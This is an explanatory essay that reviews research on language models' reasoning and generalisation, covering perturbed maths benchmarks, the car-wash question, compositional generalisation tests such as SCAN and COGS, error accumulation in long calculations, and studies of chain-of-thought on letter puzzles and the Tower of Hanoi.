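If a model gets 90% of problems right on average, its scores on sets of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of 3, so scores from 84 to 96 would be unremarkable. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a spread no wider than this calculation predicts.

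The fall in the average score is harder to dismiss, but it is smaller and rarer than the original paper implied. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their analysis did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems, and it found a statistically significant change in only 8 models.

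The new problems also contained larger numbers. In one published template, the original total was 62 toys, while the new versions used totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that, if this template was typical, arithmetic errors alone would account for 4.5 of the 5.9 percentage points by which Phi-3.5-mini's score fell. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant in four of the eight affected models. Another small model, phi-2, showed no drop when it wrote a short program to do the calculation. Apparently it could still work out which steps to take but had difficulty with the arithmetic.

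In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a reasoner who understands a question should get it right every time, so a statistical model that treats answers as random successes and failures is inappropriate. They concede that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues. An adult with pencil and paper may come close to perfect accuracy on school arithmetic, but they assert this standard without testing anyone. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points, so even in 2024 the effect was largely confined to weaker models.

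*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used a single problem, in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters and the model must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. It attempted each version 60 times. With that many attempts, chance would rarely move a success rate by more than about 13 percentage points either way, so it cannot explain these results.

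Nezhurina and colleagues also ran control problems with nearly the same wording. One asked how many girls there were in total, which again requires adding Alice to her sisters. The models handled the controls, so they could do the arithmetic and knew that Alice was a girl. The intended answer assumes that all the children share the same parents, but this applies equally to every version, so it can't explain why the models succeeded on one and failed on another.

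Taking GPT-4's most common answer from many attempts would not have helped on the versions of the problem it did badly on, because that answer was wrong. The accuracy of o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, early reasoning models that write a long chain of thought before answering, also varied strongly between versions. Nezhurina and colleagues still do not conclude that the models lacked reasoning altogether. Most of the correct answers from large models came with correct reasoning, but how often a model reasoned correctly depended on details that should not matter.

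### Irrelevant clauses and ambiguous questions

In GSM-Symbolic, adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores much more than changing the numbers did. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The stronger models' scores did not recover when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

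However, the drop may partly reflect how people normally use language. Speakers usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader might suppose that Oliver does not want the small kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones. Across all 945 usable problems, the drop was almost the same as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then selected the 117 problems whose added clauses it judged truly irrelevant. On those, the drop was 0–2 percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

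GPT-4o's drop also disappeared, so if this holds for the original problems, ambiguity explains much of the 2024 result. But the filter was strict enough to remove a clause saying that items had a different sale price last month, which many readers would consider irrelevant to what they cost now. Claude Opus, used as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. However, both judges were language models, which may have trouble with the same clauses as the models being tested.

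Not every error can be blamed on ambiguity. In another of the original problems, Liam buys supplies at prices described as current, with an added clause saying that prices were 10% lower last year. The question asks what he should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Other researchers make a small change that does affect the answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language set of simple, classic-looking problems with subtly changed conditions. The scores of leading models of early 2025 fell by more than 50% in some cases, often because the models recited the solution to the classic problem. Extra instructions and solved examples did not fix this. The paper also acknowledges that the fault is difficult to repair, because a model that always takes odd conditions literally will handle altered puzzles well but be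 too strict with users who make typos.

The same question of intent arises when only one word changes. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) altered stories that test whether a model can work out what a character thinks or wants. Changing "like" to "dislike", for example, reverses the right answer. Models fine-tuned on example answers lost 14–17% in accuracy on the altered stories, while those trained with RL lost 5–8%. Most of the RL-trained models' remaining errors came from stories where the change had left the right answer unclear, and their loss in accuracy shrank once the researchers removed those stories.

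*None of the Others* (2025) left the questions in multiple-choice tests unchanged but replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the other answers is correct. A model can no longer pick out a familiar answer and has to reject every other option. Accuracy fell across the models, which included GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. But this version is probably harder for people too. A student who only recognises the right answer when she sees it would also lose marks, even if she has not memorised the test. The drop therefore reflects both the loss of a familiar cue and an increase in difficulty.

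### The car-wash question

In early 2026 a much simpler question circulated widely. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question came from a user of the social network Mastodon, who put it to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk. People often ask whether a short trip is worth driving, but here the purpose of the trip changes the answer.

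Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* repeated the question on a larger scale for Opper, a company that sells access to many models. Each model had to choose between walking and driving and give a reason. felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* reports that 11 of the 53 were right on a single run, and that only five of those were right all ten times in a repeat test. GPT-5 was right in seven runs out of ten, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed.

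Opper also put the question to 10,000 people. Only about 70% chose to drive, although Wunderlich writes that any human instinctively knows the answer. Some may have answered carelessly or suspected a trick. Most models still did much worse than this group, though GPT-5 did about as well.

To investigate why models fail, *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. All except OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B preferred walking under all six wordings of the question. The study then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking a short way makes sense. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance along the same S-shaped curve for both destinations. The need to bring the car shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the car as a requirement would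 choose driving at any distance, so its curve would be flat. The models instead weighed the need for the car against the distance, and usually chose walking when the distance was short.

The wording may explain some failures, because the question leaves out where the car is. One user found that GPT-5.2 changed its answer from walking to driving when told that the car was at home. But *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) includes answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that discuss the convenience of a short walk without addressing where the car is.

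Not all newer models solved the problem. Opper later ran polls with different selections of models, so their results do not form a trend. Walking won 36 of 49 votes in one poll and won by 22 to 12 in another, while driving won 15 of 29 votes in a third. In a further poll, Claude Opus 4.7 voted to walk, but its explanation identified the catch partway through and concluded that one must drive.

A model's answer can also depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a framework called STAR, which tells the model to describe the situation and task before the action and result. When the prompt contained only this framework, the model chose driving in all 100 runs of a follow-up test. When the framework was part of a longer prompt, of the kind used in a commercial product, it chose driving in 0 of 20 runs with one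 version and 6 of 20 with another. The model could therefore work out that the car had to be there, but it usually failed to do so when the prompt also contained unrelated text.

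## Can models combine known parts in ways they have not seen?

The problems above change a rule or a detail of a familiar task. A problem can also be new because it combines familiar steps that did not appear together in the model's training data. Language models are a type of program called a neural network, and decades before ChatGPT, researchers were arguing about whether such networks could handle new combinations.

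### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the human mind. They observed that thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can understand "the nurse thanked the pilot" can also understand "the pilot thanked the nurse" without learning it separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that the mind processes thoughts according to how those parts are arranged. Someone who can combine the parts in one order can therefore combine them in the other.

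Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a neural network only learns associations between inputs and outputs. Suitable training might make it systematic, but engineers could equally train a network that handles the first sentence and fails on the second. The theory that minds are such networks therefore can't explain why people are systematic. If engineers instead designed a network to manipulate parts by rule, Fodor and Pylyshyn would regard it as a symbol-processing machine that happened to run on a network.

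The main reply to the early critics was that a network can represent parts and their arrangement without a separate symbol for each. Many researchers proposed mechanisms for representing structure in distributed patterns of activity, as Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) recount in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Paul Smolensky, for instance, proposed combining a pattern for "pilot" with one for the role of the person who thanks, so that later steps can recover both.

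This reply shows that networks can be systematic, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that they don't have to be. Both claims could be true, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training makes a network systematic, and under what conditions.

### Learning "jump" and testing "jump twice"

To test for compositional generalisation, researchers include every part in the training data but hold out some of the combinations. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the conditions formally. If P is the set of parts, R the set of rules for combining them and C the set of combinations, then

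P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train, C_train ∩ C_test = ∅

In other words, training covers every part and rule in the test, but none of the test's combinations.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, one of the best-known tests of this kind. A network has to translate commands into sequences of actions, so that "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. SCAN's 13 words form 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation.

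After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining ones right. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on a smaller share of the commands, accuracy was about 93% with 4% of them, 54% with 2% and 5% with 1%. However, most of these test commands were close to ones in the training data. In the 2% condition, for example, every test command without "and" or "after" had also appeared in training.

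The networks did much worse when the test differed from training in a systematic way. Lake and Baroni trained them on all commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Telling it in advance how many actions to produce raised this to 60.2%, so knowing when to stop was only part of the difficulty.

In another test, the network is trained on "jump" only as a command by itself, but on "run", "run twice" and many longer commands with the other verbs. It then has to carry out "jump twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, a 2019 review, reports that recurrent networks failed almost completely on tests of this kind, with an accuracy of 12.5%.

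*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) attributes the failure to the networks representing the new verb differently from the known ones. In the training data, "jump" never occurs next to "twice" or "left", so the network has little reason to group it with "run", whereas an English speaker already knows that "jump" is a verb. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was designed for. Models that did well on it were not necessarily good at translating the actions back into commands.

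Later work shows that this result depends heavily on the training data. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) repeated the "jump" test with small transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and added invented verbs to the training data while keeping its size about the same. With ten invented verbs, the models got 3% of the "jump" commands right on average, and with 90 they got 93%. A network trained on many verbs apparently learns that verbs are interchangeable and then needs only one example of a new verb.

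### New sentence structures

SCAN's commands are very simple, so researchers developed tests closer to ordinary language. In *COGS* (2020), by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, a model has to translate English sentences into logical formulas. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022), COGS covers 21 types of generalisation, some lexical and some structural. In a lexical case, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. In a structural case, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. Small transformers often scored close to 100% on lexical cases but close to zero on structural ones.

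*ReCOGS* (2023) attributed the failure to incidental details of the formulas. The variables in a formula are numbered by word position, so a model that has only seen phrases like "the cake on the plate" late in a sentence has never had to attach one to a low-numbered variable. Adding filler words and moving phrases to the front of the sentence raised accuracy on this case from 0% to 20.5%, which suggests that the numbering explains some of the failure.

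Moisio and colleagues found a larger cause. *ReCOGS* had also added a different kind of phrase, as in "a man painting the spaceship", to the training sentences as both subject and object. When Moisio and colleagues repeated this, accuracy was 32.0%, but it fell to 0.2% when the new phrases appeared only as subjects. If word position had been the main obstacle, the subjects alone should have been enough. Moisio and colleagues concluded that a model must be trained on several kinds of noun phrase in both positions before it treats them all as interchangeable. They then added more kinds step by step, with the following results. Each row includes the additions above it.

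| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on "the cake on the plate" as subject |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but 60% more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "eating a bone", in subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of phrase | 92.4% |

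Adding more data of the original kinds made no difference. Adding verb tenses, which vary the verbs but not the noun phrases, made a difference well within the random variation between training runs. None of the training data in these conditions included a phrase like "the cake on the plate" as a subject.

Some researchers consider the structural cases unfair. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a fair training set must show each operation with each kind of phrase it will have to handle. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never met. This is a good reply, but people have also met thousands of other structures. The table suggests that this experience is what the small models lacked.

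Another test, CFQ, asks models to translate questions such as "Who directed Elysium?" into database queries. Keysers and colleagues, who designed it, measured how much the training and test sets differ in their individual parts, called atoms, and in combinations of those parts, called compounds. They kept the first difference small and made the second as large as possible. *-CFQ* (2020) found that such tests remained difficult at every training size, although more data kept helping.

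Keysers and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the difference between training and test compounds grew. In Moisio and colleagues' SCAN experiments, however, adding verbs increased this difference and accuracy rose. The difference therefore does not by itself determine how hard a test is, because more varied training data can increase it and still make the test easier.

Pretrained language models do better on only some of these tests. Fu and Liu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two fairly small models from 2024, which scored 81% and 82% respectively on COGS, and 81% and 79% on CFQ. On SCAN's longer sequences they scored only 12% and 18%, and reinforcement learning raised the best score to 23%. Pretraining probably helped with COGS because ordinary English often uses phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects. It apparently did little to help these models produce longer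 sequences than those they were fine-tuned on.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with a different kind of training, which Fu and Liu class as meta-learning, or learning to learn. They trained a network on many small invented grammars, each of which required it to combine new words after a few examples. They reported that it generalised much as people did. This supports the reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network became systematic without built-in symbols. But it needed specially designed training, which fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity.

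### Errors in long calculations

Even a model that combines steps correctly may make a mistake when there are many steps. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models of GPT-4's generation on multi-digit multiplication and other tasks. They described each calculation as a computation graph, in which each point is an intermediate result and each arrow leads from a result to a later step that uses it.

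The graph for 27 × 35 starts with four products (7 × 5 = 35, 20 × 5 = 100, 7 × 30 = 210 and 20 × 30 = 600), and arrows lead from them to their sum, 945. Multiplying two three-digit numbers this way takes nine products, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100. The rules stay the same as the graph grows, so someone who has mastered them needs only more time and care for larger numbers.

According to He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Dziri and colleagues found that performance falls as such graphs become more complex. Dziri and colleagues suggested that the models matched fragments of calculations they had seen in training instead of following a general procedure. They also argued that errors would accumulate even in a model that did follow one.

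Suppose that a calculation has n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then

pⁿ

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes a 50-step calculation correctly with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For 100 steps, the probability is 13%. Small improvements in step accuracy have a large effect, and at 99.9% per step a 50-step calculation would succeed 95% of the time.

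The formula assumes that steps are independent, meaning that a mistake on one step does not change the chance of a mistake on another. But mistakes may cluster in difficult problems. Suppose that a model makes no mistakes on half the problems and gets 96% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but it completes 50 steps correctly about 56% of the time.

A model's accuracy on single operations may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on sequences of them. In a study by He and colleagues, models inserted items into lists, trees and other data structures, either once or repeatedly. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. Its accuracy fell much more steeply on sequences of insertions than on single ones.

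The gap was widest when the task split into branches whose results the model later had to combine. All versions were nearly perfect on the single steps of this task, but the version trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task. He et al. attribute such failures partly to accumulating errors and partly to intermediate states that single-step training does not cover.

The formula assumes that the model never repairs a mistake, so it can underestimate how often a self-correcting model succeeds. If the model found and fixed nine out of ten mistakes without making new ones, the error rate per step would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and a calculation of 50 steps would succeed about 90% of the time. Models of GPT-4's generation usually wrote an answer from start to finish without going back. Later reasoning models often check earlier steps, sometimes with a tool such as Lean.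 The formula therefore describes the 2023 models better than newer ones, and it sets no fixed limit on how many steps a model can combine.

### How many combinations training has to cover

The number of combinations grows so quickly that training cannot cover them all. Twenty skills give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 ordered chains of three, and 64 million chains of six. A developer could generate 8,000 examples for an experiment, but a model in ordinary use draws on far more than 20 skills, so it has to generalise from the chains it has seen.

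Redhardt and colleagues investigated when this works. They built families of artificial tasks, with M modules in each family. Each module was a set of weights for a small network, and they made each task by adding together at most K modules, so the number of tasks grew roughly as M^K. They then trained other networks, mostly multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks, on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

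Redhardt and colleagues found that, with enough training tasks, larger networks generalised better to unseen combinations, even though they also have more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. How a task was described to the network mattered little if the network was large enough, and both instructions in words and sets of examples worked.

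Their mathematical result helps to explain why. They proved that a multilayer perceptron can approximate any task in such a family to within an error ε using a number of neurons of order

1/√ε + M

For a given accuracy, the number of neurons therefore grows only in proportion to the number of modules. If M doubles, the number of chains of three grows eightfold, while the network needs at most about twice as many neurons. With many modules, a general solution is much more compact than a memorised list. Redhardt and colleagues have proved that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it.

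They also showed that training must include every module and must not split the modules into separate groups. If training combined modules 1 to 10 only with one another, and modules 11 to 20 only with one another, several different rules for combining modules would fit the data equally well. No amount of such data would be enough for the network to learn how to combine module 3 with module 15. In the experiments, accuracy dropped when some modules were rare, but not when a few were unusually common.

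Other experiments found little benefit from size or quantity alone. *COGITAO* (2025), which uses visual puzzles, reports no notable improvement on new combinations when models grew from 1 million to 25 million weights. The number of training examples stayed at 100,000, so this does not contradict Redhardt and colleagues, who found that size helps given sufficient data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 27–95% when image models were tested on unseen combinations. Adding more images of the same combinations was not enough to fix this. A wider range of concepts helped even with the dataset size unchanged, which agrees with what Moisio and colleagues found for phrases and verbs.

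Evidence on pretrained language models is older. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes how Qiu and colleagues tested models of different sizes on translating language into formal queries. After fine-tuning, larger models usually did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When the models learned from examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still worse than smaller fine-tuned models.

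Even a held-out combination may be less new than it looks, because it can be equivalent to one the model has already learned. For example, sorting a list of letters alphabetically and then keeping only the vowels gives the same result as doing those steps in the opposite order. A model that has learned "sort, then keep the vowels" can therefore answer correctly for "keep the vowels, then sort" without having to combine the two operations in a new way.

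*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by training small transformers on chains of such operations. Models that learned to give only the final answer got roughly 80% right when every test chain had an equivalent in training, but almost none right when no test chain did. In another experiment, the operations were random lookup tables and no two chains were equivalent. The same kind of model scored exactly 0% there, even on chains of two.

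Models that learned to write out every intermediate result did nearly perfectly on those lookup tables. But they too became less accurate when the chains were much longer or shorter than in training, or when an operation appeared in an unfamiliar position. So training has to cover each part in the positions where it can appear.

Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of real computer programs. The model improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that compute the same function, but only slightly when it did not. The researchers could not control many other differences between the programs, and they do not claim that sharing a function was the only cause of the larger improvement.

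### Tests without held-out combinations

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, argue that SCAN and COGS are poorly suited to pretrained language models because both tests assume that a model learns only from the examples supplied. Dhar and colleagues instead tested how models combine the meanings of adjectives and nouns. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.

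Dhar and colleagues tested open models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families, with up to 14 billion weights. Neither larger models nor models fine-tuned to follow instructions were consistently better. On one test, a Llama 2 model's score fell from 78 to 18 after this fine-tuning. But the researchers could still read information about the right answers from the models' internal activity, so a low score may not mean that a model lacked the relevant knowledge.

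Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, did not use a held-out set. They showed a model all 16 examples of a puzzle and asked for a Python program that reproduces them. Each input is a string of four letters, with two options for each letter, and each output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls four cells, and the examples are enough to work out which ones.

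Xu and colleagues scored each program by how compactly it described the examples. A program that links each of the eight possible letters to its own four cells needs a table with 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 entries. One that simply lists the examples needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. If L is the number of entries in a model's program, plus 20 for every example it gets wrong, the score is

100 × (320 − L) / 280

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. The table shows average scores over 30 puzzles of each kind.

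| Model | Each letter controls a row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule is equally simple in all four kinds of puzzle, but the reasoning models usually found it only when each letter controlled a row. A row is continuous text, while a column's cells are spread across several lines, so part of the difficulty may be in reading the grid.

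Models with the same low score could also fail in different ways. On the random puzzles, o3-mini's programs were almost always correct but little shorter than a list of the examples. On the row puzzles, GPT-4o wrote compact programs that got nearly every example wrong. When a correct program scores low, the model may have missed the rule or simply used the safer way to reproduce 16 examples. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't tell from their scores how well the models of late 2026 would do.

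## Does step-by-step reasoning work beyond the training data?

A chain of thought can turn one unfamiliar problem into several familiar ones. A model may never have seen a problem that involves adding 27 and 35, reversing the digits of the sum and adding again, but once it has written 62, it next has only to reverse a two-digit number. Pruthi and colleagues found that small transformers handled new chains of operations far better when they wrote out every intermediate result.

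Writing out steps helps only if the model chooses the right step each time and carries it out correctly. Two studies from 2025 reported that chains of thought break down outside familiar conditions. One used artificial problems with a fully known training set, and the other made well-known puzzles larger until models failed.

### Letter puzzles with a known training set

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, uses strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. To apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

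The models got every problem right when the test used the same sequence of operations as the training data, but they did much worse on new sequences.

| Sequences in training | Sequence in the test | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

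In the first row, the models applied F1 correctly and then applied the wrong operation. In training problems that began with F1, the second operation was always F2, and the models kept to that pattern even when the problem called for F1 again. In a published example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was given the problem of applying F1 twice to HUSP. The correct answer is HUSP, because two shifts of 13 places go once round the alphabet. The model correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU.

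Even the 0.01% is a coincidence, because F1 and F2 have the same effect on strings such as ANAN. A model that applies the wrong operation to one of them still gets the right answer. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

The last two rows show the opposite error, a correct answer with a wrong intermediate string. Shifting the letters and moving the first one to the end give the same result in either order, so the models could follow the order they knew and still reach the right answer. Zhao and colleagues then added F3, which reverses the string. The order of F2 and F3 usually affects the result, and models trained on one order got 0% on the other.

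These results are good evidence that writing out the steps does not by itself lead a model to learn the general rule, which is to apply whichever operation comes next in the problem. But with only two operations, "after F1, apply F2" fits the training data in the first row just as well. Moisio and colleagues' small transformers needed training on many invented verbs before they handled a new one like the others. DataAlchemy gave its models far less variety, so we can infer little from it about models trained on thousands of different operations.

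Zhao and colleagues also found that a model trained on strings of the letters A to M failed on strings of N to Z. This is understandable for F1, because the model could not have learned from its training data which letter N shifts to. But F2 only changes the order of the letters, so a model that had learned the general operation would have succeeded with any letters.

Changing the length of the strings also caused complete failure. Models trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with strings of two, three, five or six letters. When one model had to apply F1 and F2 to IGLLQ, the correct answer was TYYDV, but it answered TYYV, which is four letters long, like the training strings.

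To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the problem at random. Accuracy fell steadily as the changes became more frequent, and insertions usually did the most damage. Changes to the letters and operations lowered accuracy much more than changes to the surrounding text. However, this test doesn't isolate format, because deleting an operation also changes how many steps the problem needs.

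A little further training restored much of the lost accuracy. For new sequences of operations, accuracy recovered quickly once new examples made up about 0.015% of the available data, or about 70 examples if that is a share of all four-letter strings. For new arrangements of letters, fine-tuning helped only when the added strings were close to those in the test. Zhao and colleagues call fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems without giving the model an abstract skill. The quick recovery also counts in the models' favour under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which favours systems that need few examples of a new task, although here people had to supply those examples.

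### Are the DataAlchemy models too small?

The DataAlchemy models were trained only on letter puzzles, and some have as few as 62,000 weights. An obvious objection is that a large language model, trained on text that includes explanations of alphabets, ciphers and instructions, might learn the general rule where a tiny model learns only patterns specific to its training examples.

In a revised version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues answer that they found the same pattern in models they trained with up to 3 billion weights. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion, on the letter puzzles. On a new combination of known operations, Llama 3 got 8.52% right and Qwen3 got 0.01%. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, both models got 0% on one-step problems. On three-step problems, Llama 3 got 0% and Qwen3 got 0.26%.

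This answer addresses size but not breadth of experience. The fine-tuning used 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about three million examples (counting repeats) of one narrow kind of problem. So much repetition may have taught the models a rigid format, regardless of what they could do before. Zhao and colleagues report that pretrained models gave random answers to the puzzles without this training, which suggests that the puzzles were new to them. But the published examples contain only the labels F1 and F2, which a model can't interpret without a definition. A more direct test would explain both operations in ordinary words to an unmodified model and ask it to apply them in a new order.

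Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test is the expected error on the test, R_train is the average error on n training examples, and B is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no problems in common.

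The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, which may be much smaller. If the test contains only sequences that training left out, then Δ = 1, and with B = 1 the right-hand side is at least 2. Since the error can't exceed 1, the formula is consistent with every outcome from a perfect score to total failure, and only the experiments can support the claim that chains of thought fail outside the training distribution.

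### The Tower of Hanoi and Apple's other puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which received wide press coverage. The study tested much larger models, trained for reasoning, on four puzzles that can be scaled up without changing the rules.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move,

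M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Ten disks therefore take 1,023 moves, and 15 disks take 32,767. The procedure is the same at every size.

In the river-crossing puzzle, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. A program checked every move, and the researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size.

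On the smallest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models matched or beat the reasoning versions while writing less. The reasoning versions did better at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size both fell to near zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Yet Claude failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may have had few examples in their training data.

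Two further findings made the collapse harder to explain. As the puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Accuracy also did not improve when the researchers put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle in the prompt.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, argued that the test's design caused the collapse. One objection concerned the length of the answers. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and Apple had allowed 64,000.

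| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,200 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |

No model could have written out the solution for 15 disks within the output limit. But the models had already failed at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the limit. This gap didn't appear in Lawsen's original version, which assumed that models write out the whole list again at each step of their reasoning and so would use up the limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen acknowledged in the corrected version that the models fail well before reaching the limit.

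Lawsen then argued that the models stop early to limit the length of their answers, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some incomplete answers, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that, in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first illegal or mistaken move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen's objection about the river crossing was stronger. Apple's study had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution, and had counted every answer as a failure. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable, so the correction changes the size of the test more than its result.

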